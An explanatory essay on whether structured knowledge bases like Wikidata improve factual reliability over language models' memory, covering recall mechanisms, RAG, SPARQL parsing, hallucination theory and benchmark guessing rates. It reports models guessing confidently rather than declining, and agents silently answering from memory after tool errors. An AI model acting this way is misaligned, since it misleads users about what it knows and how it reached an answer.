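# Structured Knowledge Bases Versus Free Text Generation for Factual Reliability

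## What changes when a fact sits in a database instead of a model's weights?

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the network, called weights. The information about the world that the model can reproduce from its weights alone is its *parametric knowledge*. A *knowledge base* stores facts in a fixed, machine-readable form that software can query exactly. Examples include a company's customer database and Wikidata, a free collection of facts that volunteers edit and the Wikimedia Foundation hosts alongside Wikipedia.

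A database and a language model's weights can both supply the capital of Ireland, but a wrong answer from the model reads as fluently as a right one. A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is called a *hallucination*. Many engineers hope to reduce hallucinations by connecting models to explicit stores of facts. Whether this works depends on how each kind of store behaves.

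### How a model recalls a fact

No line in the weights reads "Dublin is the capital of Ireland." A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to the vector at each position:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

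Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately, and much of what a model has learned about named things seems to be stored there. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealized case. Once the tokens "Michael" and "Jordan" have combined into one feature that represents the man, fixed weights from that feature add related facts to the vector, such as that he plays basketball. Real models are more complicated because they represent far more features than they have neurons and spread each feature across many neurons.

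In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 and GPT-J retrieve a fact. They gave each model about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and then disabled parts of the computation. Early MLP layers added many associated words to the representation of the subject's last token ("Music"). Information about the relation ("is owned by") then reached the final position of the prompt, and attention in the upper layers extracted the matching attribute, "Apple", from the enriched subject. Blocking the final position's access to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Both models are small and old, and other models may store facts differently. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based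 models, factual associations lie more in attention than in the MLPs.

Recall is a computation triggered by the wording of a question, and it can fail even when the model's weights encode the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes facts a model hasn't encoded from facts it has encoded but can't recall. The researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with eight attempts at every task. A fact counted as encoded if the model could usually reproduce it when shown the passage leading up to it. It counted as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. For example, a model may be able to name the club where Oasis played their first gig but fail when asked which band played its first gig there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models of 2025, encoded 95–98% of the facts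 but failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning.

### How a knowledge graph holds one

Wikidata is a *knowledge graph*, a knowledge base whose facts are links between entities. Its unit is the *triple*: subject, property and value, as in (Dublin, country, Ireland). Names make poor handles for this purpose. "Lincoln" may mean a president, a car brand or any of several cities, and Wikidata has one item called "Elvis Presley" for the singer and another for his self-titled album. So every item has its own identifier, a number that begins with Q, and every property has one that begins with P. Part of the item for Joe Biden, Q6279, looks like this:

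| Property | Value | Qualifiers |
|---|---|---|
| instance of (P31) | human (Q5) | |
| date of birth (P569) | November 20, 1942 | |
| position held (P39) | Vice President of the United States | start: January 20, 2009; end: January 20, 2017 |
| position held (P39) | President of the United States (Q11696) | start: January 20, 2021; end: January 20, 2025 |

*Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used the triple in the last row, (Q6279, P39, Q11696), to express the fact that Biden is president. The triple has not changed since, but a *qualifier*, an extra property and value attached to the statement, supplies the end date. Software that ignores the qualifier will wrongly report that Biden is still president.

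A Wikidata statement can also carry a rank, which marks a value as preferred or deprecated, and an optional reference to a source. The reference gives the statement's *provenance*, the record of where a fact or an answer came from. An *ontology* formally defines what kinds of things a graph contains and how they may be related. Wikidata's ontology is loose. It uses "instance of" to tie Biden to the class of humans and "subclass of" to arrange classes into a hierarchy, but breaking a rule such as "one capital per territory" only raises a warning for editors.

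In October 2026 Wikidata held more than 123 million entities, but that number overstates its coverage of everyday subjects. About a third of the items have been catalog records for scholarly articles, according to The Signpost (2026), the Wikipedia community's newspaper. These records are now in a separate graph.

Programs read a knowledge graph through a query language, SPARQL. The equivalent for relational databases, the linked tables in which companies typically keep their records, is SQL. A query describes a pattern and the database returns whatever matches it. The following one, with names written out where Wikidata uses identifiers, asks for the most populous country in Europe:

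```
SELECT ?x WHERE {
  ?x  instance_of  country .
  ?x  continent    Europe .
  ?x  population   ?people .
}
ORDER BY DESC(?people) LIMIT 1
```

A database query retrieves facts instead of predicting them. Two runs over the same data give the same result, and if a bad entry makes that result wrong, someone can find the entry and fix it. *Large Language Models, Knowledge Graphs and Search Engines* (Hogan, Vrandečić and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the indirect remedy for a language model, which is to clean the training text and train again, with no guarantee that the error will go away. Vrandečić helped to found Wikidata, so this is an insider's comparison, but the point about repair is hard to dispute.

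### One question, five designs

Xu and colleagues report that GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, answered "Germany" when asked "What is the biggest country in Europe by population?" The reference answer is Russia. Although the mistake is weak evidence about current models, the question is useful to follow because each way of connecting a model to facts can get it wrong at a different point.

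In *closed-book answering* the model gets the question and nothing else: no search, no document, no database. The words "biggest", "Europe" and "population" set off whatever associations training made strongest. Germany is the most populous member of the European Union, and plenty of text must say so, which probably explains the slip. The user sees one confident word and cannot tell a lucky or unlucky guess from a solid recollection. (Models guess partly because of how developers train and grade them.)

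In *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, software fetches passages that resemble the question and pastes them into the prompt for the model to use in its answer. A page that ranks European countries by population gives the model the right answer, but a page about the European Union leads it back to Germany. RAG does worse on questions that call for a full list, since the list may not appear in any single passage. Hogan and colleagues asked an assistant with web search for Fellows of the ACM, a computing society, born in Latin America. It searched five sites and listed three people, none of whom was among the four on the society's official list for the region. That was around the start of 2025, and search-equipped assistants have improved since.

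Even with the right passage in its prompt, a model may answer from memory instead. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?" Averaged over six kinds of fact, the models gave the memorized answer 24% of the time, and larger models did so more often. In one 14-billion-parameter model, changing only the question's template shifted the share of memorized answers by 95 percentage points. All 31 models were more likely to give the false answer when the prompt included a fluent passage elaborating on it. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for today's biggest systems, but the results show that text in a prompt influences a model's answer without always determining it.

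A third design retrieves facts from a graph instead of text passages. In October 2025 Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association that develops Wikidata's software, opened a service for this called the Wikidata Embedding Project. It turns Wikidata's statements into vectors, so that a program can find the entries closest in meaning to a question and place them in the prompt. These facts are clean and short, but closeness in meaning is the wrong test for the question about Europe. Finding the "biggest" country requires comparing several dozen, and a similarity search returns only the few entries that best match the wording. If Russia is not among them, the model will pick the largest country that is, and the answer will look well sourced. The population figures may also come from different years, and the model still has to compare them itself.

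When the model generates a query, the database does the comparison exactly, and the model only has to translate the question. *Semantic parsing* turns the question into a formal query like the one above, and *entity linking* matches each name in it to the right entry. Either step can fail. Xu and colleagues point out that entity linkers, given this question, found "Europe" (Q46) but missed "country" (Q6256), because the word does not look like a name. A query without that condition ranks everything in Europe that has a population, so the European Union could rank first even though the database ran the query correctly. Their own system, WikiSP, made a similar mistake about the film *A Bronx Tale*, looking up the filming location when the user wanted to know where the story takes place. It showed the answer in terms of the query, so an attentive user could catch the mismatch. When a query returned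 nothing, it used GPT-3 instead and labeled the result as a guess.

Current systems often let the model work as an *agent*, in several rounds. In each round, the model issues a *tool call*, a structured request to outside software, and uses the result to choose its next step. It might look up the identifier for Europe, find the population property, run a query, detect that the top result is a union of states, add the missing condition and run the query again. The model can recover from many of the failures above this way, but it has to detect that something is wrong, which introduces new failures. It may accept the first plausible result, or answer from memory after an error without telling the user. A user who wants to check the answer also has to read a chain of calls.

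### Accuracy, abstention, faithfulness and honesty

People who say that a database makes a model "more reliable" may mean any of four things, and a system can have one without the others.

*Accuracy* is agreement with the facts. For a single answer it is a matter of right or wrong. For a list, researchers use two scores. *Exact match* is the share of questions answered exactly. *F1* gives partial credit by balancing precision (the share of the given answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that are given):

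F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When Hogan and colleagues asked the assistant for ACM Fellows from Europe, it gave five names, all correct, out of a possible 201. Precision was perfect, but recall was about 2.5% and F1 roughly 0.05.

*Abstention* is declining to answer or saying that the answer is not known. A database does something similar by default, since a query with no match returns nothing. But an empty result shows only that the fact is missing from the database or that the query was bad, and a model that receives it can still guess.

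*Faithfulness* is agreement between an answer and the source it is supposed to be based on. If a model reads "The capital of Poland is London" and answers "London", its answer is faithful but wrong. Answering "Warsaw" and citing that sentence would be correct but unfaithful, and people who rely on the citation would find that it doesn't support the answer.

A model is *honest* when what it asserts matches what it internally represents as true. GPT-3's answer "Germany" was inaccurate, but the output alone can't show that it was dishonest. If the network's internal state favored Germany, the answer was an honest mistake. Calderon and colleagues found that a model can encode a fact but be unable to retrieve it under a given phrasing, which looks more like a failure of recall than a lie. A Wikidata lookup may correct the answer without making the model more honest, since the model could be just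 as likely to misreport the result.

### From expert systems to Wikidata

People were writing down knowledge for machines before language models existed. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s ran on hand-written if-then rules for narrow fields. Doug Lenat's Cyc, begun in the 1980s, aimed to cover all of common sense. By 2023 it had taken about 2,000 person-years of work and held tens of millions of hand-written assertions, many as basic as "animals have heads". Stephen Wolfram, who built a rival system for computable knowledge, called Cyc "a magnificent experiment" in *Remembering Doug Lenat* (2023) and said it showed the need for frameworks beyond logic alone. Other projects collected simpler facts in larger numbers. Hogan, in *unrethinking the semantic web*, dates the first standard for graph data on the web to 1998–99, DBpedia (a graph extracted from Wikipedia) to 2007 and SPARQL to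 2008. Freebase, a collaborative graph that Google later acquired, was for years the standard knowledge base for testing question answering. Wikidata opened in October 2012, and in December 2014 Google announced that it would close Freebase in Wikidata's favor. Since then much of the effort has gone into *neurosymbolic systems*, which combine a neural network with explicit symbols such as stored facts, queries or rules.

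### The two rival claims

Advocates of explicit stores believe facts should be kept where people can inspect them. The fullest statement of this view is *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), by Doug Lenat and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of purely neural AI. They describe a physician who asked ChatGPT for the source of a surprising answer and was given a nonexistent article attributed to real authors and a real journal. They argue that a trustworthy system should produce a trace of its reasoning, as Cyc does, so that it can keep answering "Why is that?" until it reaches known ground truths, with the source of every fact and rule on record.

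Lenat and Marcus consider knowledge graphs such as Wikidata far too limited, because triples cannot express a sentence about what one government wants another to fear. But richer logic is harder to reason with, as Lenat admitted. Cyc's general theorem prover had timed out on over a million queries in a row, so the team switched it off and relied on more than 1,100 specialized reasoners. Lenat and Marcus recommend a hybrid in which the symbolic system checks the language model's claims and the language model proposes new entries.

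Wikimedia Deutschland's *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025) argues that connecting models to Wikidata through RAG should reduce wrong answers and let users trace the sources. It adds that daily editing should keep Wikidata more current than a model's training data. *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026), also from Wikimedia Deutschland, repeats the argument and calls the data "verified". Neither document reports a measured reduction in wrong answers.

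The opposing claim is that bigger, better trained models with ordinary web search make such stores unnecessary. Hogan and colleagues describe, and reject, a blunt version of this argument, that there is little reason to structure information if machines can understand everything on the internet. People who make the argument usually draw on *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton describes how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision made short-term gains by building their own understanding into the machine, then lost to general methods that used more computation. Cyc fits this pattern well, but Wikidata fits it less well because a model that looks up a population figure does not have that figure built in. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026), Anna Rogers also objects that language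 models may work because of the scale of human data they learn from, and not just computation.

Calderon and colleagues provide better evidence for the second camp. If leading models already encode nearly every fact in a broad sample of Wikipedia, a second copy in a database adds little, and the remaining problem is recall. Intermediate reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not produce directly. However, every fact in their sample came from Wikipedia, had a single answer and did not change with time. The sample therefore excludes the cases that advocates of databases rely on most, such as a company's unpaid invoices, which meet none of those conditions.

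Specialists in knowledge graphs have begun to ask whether they should keep building them. Troncy (2025) raised the question in the subtitle of *Building knowledge graphs for 20 years*, a keynote at one of the field's main conferences. Few people on either side of the debate want a model to answer everything from memory. They disagree about whether a curated store still adds enough correct answers, or enough checkable ones, to justify maintaining it once a model can search the web and reason at length about what it finds.

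## How reliable is a language model that answers from memory?

A knowledge base is worth maintaining only if it supplies facts that the model would otherwise get wrong. The best models of late 2026 answer most specialist questions correctly without search or a database. When they can't answer correctly, several of them still give a wrong answer more often than they decline to answer.

### Why rare facts go missing

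Much of what a language model learns has a pattern. Spelling largely follows rules, so a model trained on enough English can spell words that were rare in its training data. A person's birthday can't be worked out from a rule, so a model can learn it only from a text that states it, and the fewer such texts there are, the less likely the model is to get the date right.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of them wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

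The paper, three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI, explains such errors statistically. It starts from a task that is easier than writing true statements, which is sorting true statements from false ones. Take a pile in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can serve as a sorter, because it assigns a probability to every piece of text: whatever it rates above a set threshold counts as "true". A model that rarely writes falsehoods must put most of its probability on true statements, so it will also sort well. It follows that a model that sorts badly must write falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

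error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (valid answers / wrong answers) − δ

The fraction in brackets is small when a question has many more wrong answers than valid ones. The symbol δ stands for miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and those statements' share of real text. Standard training pushes δ toward zero, because a model with a large gap could lower its training error just by rescaling its probabilities.

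If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, the model assigns all 365 dates the same probability. That probability, 1 in 365, is just below the threshold of 1 in 364 (one over the number of wrong dates), so the model labels every date false. This mislabels the true half of the pile, so the sorting error rate is one half. Doubling it gives 1, so nearly every birthday the model writes for such people will be wrong.

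The paper estimates how often this situation arises with a method Alan Turing devised for judging how much a sample has missed. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. Then roughly 20% of further mentions would concern people whose birthday is not in the training text. A well-calibrated model will therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a simpler version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The later paper extends it to models that receive questions and can reply "I don't know". It also shows that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate only slightly above this minimum.

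The theorem assumes that people ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it. Users will see fewer errors than it predicts if they ask mostly about Einstein, and more if they ask about their neighbors. The theorem also covers only *base models*, which have been trained on large amounts of text but have had no further training. Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that all models must hallucinate. They note that a database of questions and answers combined with a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered what it covered and said "I don't know" to everything else, though it would leave most questions unanswered.

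No language model, however large, can recall an arbitrary fact that its training text never contained. More text helps because facts that appeared only once then appear several times, and some researchers instead train models to look up rare facts. Calderon and colleagues found that leading models, by contrast, have usually encoded well-documented facts and err on them when recall fails. The two results are compatible because a fact in Wikipedia usually appears in many other places too, while a date in a local obituary may appear only there.

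Comparing languages can show how a fact's rarity affects a model's answers, because a fact repeated on thousands of English pages may hardly appear in a smaller language. *FactNet* (Shen, Lai et al., 2026) matched 1.7 billion Wikidata statements with passages from 316 language editions of Wikipedia. Five languages supplied 63% of the matches, and the bottom 200 supplied less than 3%. In a test of 2,000 facts, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, hallucinated on 22.4% in English and 44.1% in the lowest tier of languages. Its refusal rate was below 3%.

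GPT-4o is old enough that these rates are weak evidence about current models. The near-doubling between languages fits the account of rare facts, but GPT-4o's weaker command of the less-covered languages could also produce it. Noise in the data probably contributes less, because human checkers judged 94% of the dataset's matches correct in the best-covered languages and 88% in the lowest tier, a much smaller gap than in GPT-4o's answers.

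### Why a model guesses instead of declining

Developers can train a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks a fact, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this answer. They examined ten widely used benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and programming. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit.

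A small example shows the incentive to guess. On a 100-question test, a model can reliably answer 60 questions correctly. For each of the other 40, its best guess has a 25% chance of being right. If it leaves those 40 blank, it gets 60 right and none wrong. If it guesses, it gets 70 right and 30 wrong on average.

| Points for a wrong answer | Score if it declines | Expected score if it guesses |
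|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| −1 | 60 | 40 |
| −3 | 60 | −20 |

If a test gives one point for a correct answer, deducts *p* points for a wrong one, and gives zero for declining, a model that is right with probability *c* can expect *c* − *p*(1 − *c*) points from answering. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than declining only when *c* is greater than *p*/(1 + *p*). With no penalty for mistakes, guessing is better than declining whenever the model has any chance of being right.

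Kalai and colleagues use the same rule in reverse, to set the penalty for a wrong answer. An examiner who wants answers only above a confidence level *t* should set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). That is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its own formula) and 9 points for 90%. They want test designers to state the threshold in each question, so that one model can adapt to both cautious and uncautious users. They also want this done in the mainstream benchmarks, because developers competing for leaderboard positions can ignore the separate hallucination tests that already exist.

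The mathematics here is hardly disputable, but it shows only that guessing is the best strategy on such tests. It doesn't show how much of the guessing in real models comes from developers optimizing for them. The paper does reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The base model's probabilities matched its success rate well, and after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, they matched it less well. So something in later training can damage a model's calibration, but grading rules are only one candidate. Human raters who prefer a confident answer would push in the same direction. (Whether a guess is also dishonest is a separate question.)

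### Closed-book scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers measure a model's recall by asking it short questions with a single answer and giving it no tools. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) contains 1,000 such questions, selected and cleaned up from a benchmark that OpenAI released in late 2024. In September 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score on it, ahead of the more recent GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes Google's FACTS suite, whose parametric part uses questions that many users have shown interest in. Wikipedia supports every answer, so each one was probably in the model's training data, and the facts either don't change or are tied to a date.

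These tests are harder than everyday use. FACTS includes only questions that remained challenging for models, so a score of 70% on it would not mean that 30% of ordinary factual answers are wrong. However, facts supported by Wikipedia are not the rarest, and the theory above predicts worse results on rarer ones.

The most recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models independently of their developers. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces a question from the original version about when the philosopher Paul Redding coined the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". Models are told to give only the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. The questions, which an AI agent wrote from academic and industry sources, cover business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and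 science, engineering and mathematics. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 questions, which the firm keeps private, and models may not use tools.

The test's best-known measure is its "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

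The rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and it measures the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. "Guessing rate" is therefore a clearer name, though still imprecise, because the rate also counts wrong answers that come from false information the model learned and assigns high confidence. In the 100-question example, the model that always guesses has a rate of 100% (30 of 30), and the model that declines has a rate of 0% (0 of 40). Both models learned the same 60 facts, and the guesser has the higher accuracy.

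Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it did not get right. The model ranked second for accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, gives guessing rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

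The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Two of the three measures are enough to calculate the third and the breakdown of each model's answers. Entries marked "about" below are calculated this way and may be off by a point or two, or by a few points for Fable's guessing rate.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Guessing rate | Net score |
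|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 9% | about 57% | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | about 50% | 4% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.2's guessing rate is about five times that of Gemini 4 Carbon, but it gives only two to three times as many wrong answers because it has far fewer questions left to guess on. GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy must lie between those of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, so its 59% guessing rate means it answers between 12% and 21% of all questions incorrectly. Gemini 4 Argon is very rarely wrong, but it fails to give a full answer half the time.

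A model can have a low guessing rate and still know very little. On an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A network that small can store little specialist knowledge, but it can learn to decline to answer.

The rate also depends on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the model had a guessing rate of 15% and an accuracy of 50% on the older question set. A month later, its guessing rate on the new set was 4%. Artificial Analysis (2026) explains that in between it removed questions that were too easy or already public, added new ones and corrected those that were ambiguous or had errors. Flawed questions may have accounted for many of Argon's apparent guesses, since if a model answers only when its confidence is high, most of the answers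 marked wrong will be ones where the answer key is wrong. GPT-6 Astra's rate only fell from 51% to 50%. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, though the gap between 4% and 59% is too large to explain this way.

A model's general ability does not determine how it behaves when it doesn't know an answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper in which Artificial Analysis introduced the test, reported that MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b, two capable models of the time, did poorly on it because they guessed so much. Llama 3.1 405B, an older and much larger model that lagged on general tasks, did well. By November 2026, the top two models on the firm's general index were also the two most accurate on this test, but both had high guessing rates.

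Understanding the incentive to guess has not removed it. Fourteen months after the paper by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's own leading model guessed more often when it didn't know the answer than its predecessor had a few weeks earlier. Google's results show that a developer can train a capable model to decline rather than guess, with some loss of accuracy. Argon's accuracy was 5 percentage points lower than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an earlier Google model, on the same question set. Leaderboards have also begun to change. Artificial Analysis now gives a low guessing rate 5% of the weight in its general index and gives accuracy on the same questions 10%.

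### What a knowledge base has to beat

The case for relying on a model alone has become much stronger in a year. When the test launched in November 2025, the best models were right only slightly more often than they were wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Artificial Analysis later reported a top accuracy of 57% on that first question set, for GPT-5.5, and then 67%, for Claude Fable 5.1. The revised set dropped the easiest questions, which lowered most models' scores, but Fable 5.2 still reached 79%.

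Those are obscure questions in six broad fields, and the model answers them without anyone having built a schema or matched names to identifiers. A knowledge graph would be unlikely to do as well. Wikidata is unlikely to record when a philosopher coined a phrase, and if it does, the model must still find the right item and property. On such questions, a general-purpose store helps only where it covers facts the model lacks, and often few people have written those facts down.

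How much the remaining errors matter depends on the consequences of a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns one point and declining earns nothing. By the table's figures, Claude Fable 5.2 outscores Gemini 4 Carbon until the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about 3 points. At a penalty of 9 points, which corresponds to a 90% confidence threshold, Argon scores highest, with roughly 29 points per 100 questions, compared with about 17 for Carbon and about −29 for Fable. (The models might behave differently if the prompt stated the penalty, as Kalai and colleagues recommend.) Someone checking a drug dose should therefore choose a different model from someone drafting quiz questions, and only the person checking the dose has much reason to pay for a curated source.

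A store can be far less reliable and still outperform a model's memory on facts that no training text contains, such as a company's unpaid invoices or the result of last week's election. The best any model in the table can do from memory on such facts is decline to answer.

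## How does a model query Wikidata, and how often is it right?

A database runs exactly the query it receives, so when a model answers from Wikidata, most mistakes happen while the model translates the question into a query. Systems do this fairly well for short questions about well-known people and places, where the best F1 scores are around 80 out of 100. They do much worse on the long questions that people post on Wikidata's help forum. An agent from 2024 fully answered one in six of those, and the later systems with published scores, which run on models from 2024 and 2025, are at most slightly better.

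### From a question to a query

WikiSP, which Xu and colleagues built at Stanford in 2023, is a simple example of semantic parsing. A user might ask it, "What car models does GM make?"

In the first step, entity linking, a separate program called ReFinED searches the question for names and returns General Motors (Q81965). It misses "car models", which also has a Wikidata item (automobile model, Q3231690).

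The question and the linker's output then go to the parser, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that the team fine-tuned on about 2,400 questions paired with queries. It writes this, with prefixes left out:

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?x WHERE {
  ?x  instance_of/subclass_of*  automobile_model .
  ?x  manufacturer              Q81965 .
}
```

The first condition finds everything that is an automobile model, directly or through any number of subclasses. The second keeps only those that General Motors makes. Wikidata runs the query and returns the list.

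Standard SPARQL for Wikidata would use the IDs P31, P279, Q3231690 and P176 where this version uses words. The researchers counted about 150,000 classes and 3,000 properties that matter for ordinary questions, and doubted that a model could memorize all the IDs. Class and property names are unique, so the researchers let the model write names and used ordinary software to convert them to IDs. This raised exact match by 2 percentage points.

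Individual entities keep their Wikidata ID numbers because many of them share a name. If the entity linker misses one, the parser can copy its name from the question, and the software then looks up the most popular match. This fallback raised the score by 2.3 points, while removing the entity linker lowered it by 9.1 points.

Newer models may have memorized more of Wikidata's numeric identifiers. Fitch (2026), in *Natural Language Knowledge Graph Query Execution*, cites a 2025 study in which models reproduced real Wikidata identifiers that the researchers had masked in the prompt. If models have memorized identifiers, a high score on Wikidata partly measures memory, and the same model could do worse on a graph absent from its training data. But Fitch also cites another 2025 study in which fine-tuned models reached 61% on DBpedia, whose identifiers are readable words, and 13% on Wikidata.

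### Where WikiSP went wrong

To test the parser, WikiSP, Xu and colleagues converted an older set of questions, WebQuestionsSP, from Freebase to Wikidata and named the new version WikiWebQuestions. The questions come from Google's search suggestions, so they are short and mostly about popular subjects. WikiSP had an exact match of 65.5% and an F1 of 71.9 on the test set. Exact match was 75.6% on the 454 development questions, which the team used while building the system.

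The researchers then went through the 111 development questions that WikiSP failed:

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity linking | 35.1% | The parser picked out "allied invasion of France", but the lookup found no item by that name |
| Arguably no error | 18.0% | For "what did Boudicca do?" it returned her occupation instead of the position she held |
| Wrong property | 17.1% | For what Martin Luther King Jr. did in his life, it looked up his occupation instead of his movement |
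| Missing condition | 5.4% | For the countries around Egypt, it returned everything that borders Egypt |
| Other | 24.4% | |

The examples of Boudicca and King show why choosing the right property is hard. Both questions ask what someone did, but the expected answer is under "position held" for one and "movement" for the other. The parser cannot determine from the wording which property to use, because the choice depends on what volunteers have entered about each person and which property the benchmark's annotator preferred.

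Some of the failures are problems with the answer key. Wikidata had no residence for Patrick Henry, so the reference query for "where did Patrick Henry live?" used his place of birth. WikiSP's query used residence, which was closer to the question, but it returned nothing and got no credit.

### Did adding a parser halve GPT-3's errors?

Xu and colleagues also measured how WikiSP did with GPT-3's labeled guesses as a fallback. Their results on the development questions were:

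| | Right | Incomplete | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 alone | 66.4% | 26.5% | 7.1% |
| WikiSP, then GPT-3 | 90.8% | 5.5% | 3.7% |

Of the 90.8%, WikiSP supplied 75.6 percentage points and GPT-3's guesses supplied the other 15.2. The researchers emphasize that the error rate fell by about half, from 7.1% to 3.7%.

The 3.7% error rate assumes that the user rejects every wrong answer from WikiSP and keeps every right one. The calculation assigns GPT-3 every question that WikiSP failed, whether the query returned nothing or a wrong answer. But the software can detect only an empty result. When a query returns a wrong answer, the user sees it first, presented as a fact from Wikidata, and gets GPT-3's guess only after rejecting it.

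The paper doesn't report how many of the 111 failures were wrong answers rather than empty results, so the real error rate is unknown. GPT-3 was wrong on about 15% of the questions that WikiSP failed, so each wrong parser answer that an inattentive user accepts adds about 0.85 of an error. The combined error rate climbs back to 7.1%, cancelling the benefit, once users accept wrong answers on 4% of all questions, which is about 18 of the 454, or one in six of WikiSP's failures.

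Users would catch some of these errors, such as when the parser confuses a film's setting with its filming location. A wrong entity is harder to notice. For example, Wikidata often has separate items for a fictional character in the book and in each film series, and a user who doesn't already know the answer has little reason to suspect that the parser picked the wrong one.

The parser's advantage also disappeared on unfamiliar questions. The 50 questions in QALD-7 are more complex, researchers wrote them by hand, and there are only 100 examples for training. WikiSP answered 38% of the questions exactly, while GPT-3 answered 62% correctly from memory.

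### An agent that starts with small queries

WikiSP has to write its whole query without seeing how Wikidata describes the subject. A person who knows SPARQL rarely works that way. They look at a few pages, run a small query, see what comes back and add to it. Liu, Semnani and colleagues (2024), in *SPINACH*, built an agent that imitates this, with GPT-4o as the model. It has five actions:

- search Wikidata for items and properties that match some text
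- open an item and read its statements
- see a few examples of how editors use a property
- run a SPARQL query
- stop, which makes the last query the final answer

At each step the model writes a short note on what to do next, chooses one action and receives the result. It is instructed to start with very simple queries, check its assumptions and add one piece at a time. It has 15 actions. If it starts repeating itself, or stops when its last query returned nothing, the software returns it to an earlier point.

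One published run shows how the model can make up an identifier and how the loop lets it correct the mistake. The question was which instruments are played by people who studied at the University of Washington and are affiliated with its School of Music. The agent looked up the school and the relevant properties, but made up the identifier Q1063349 for the university. Its query and two simpler versions all returned nothing. The agent then opened Q1063349 and found that it was a hamlet in Russia. It searched for the university, found the correct identifier and completed the query, taking 13 actions in total.

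The agent recovered because Wikidata listed nobody as having studied at the hamlet. If the invented number had belonged to another university, a query for its graduates would have returned plausible names, and the agent would have had much less reason to check.

Liu and colleagues tested the agent on new questions because existing question sets were simple or machine-made. Wikidata has a forum called "Request a query", where people ask for help with SPARQL. Three experts took 320 queries from its discussions and wrote a self-contained question for each. One example is a request for citizens of Norway who have worked as teachers, with their dates of birth and their numbers in a historical register where available. The average query has 8.9 clauses, compared with 2.6 in WikiWebQuestions, and no two have the same structure.

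The results on the 165 test questions were:

| System | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from memory | 0.0% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o writing one query | 0.6% | 3.9 |
| WikiSP | 1.2% | 7.1 |
| Think-on-Graph with GPT-4 | 1.8% | 7.2 |
| SPINACH agent with GPT-4o | 16.4% | 45.3 |

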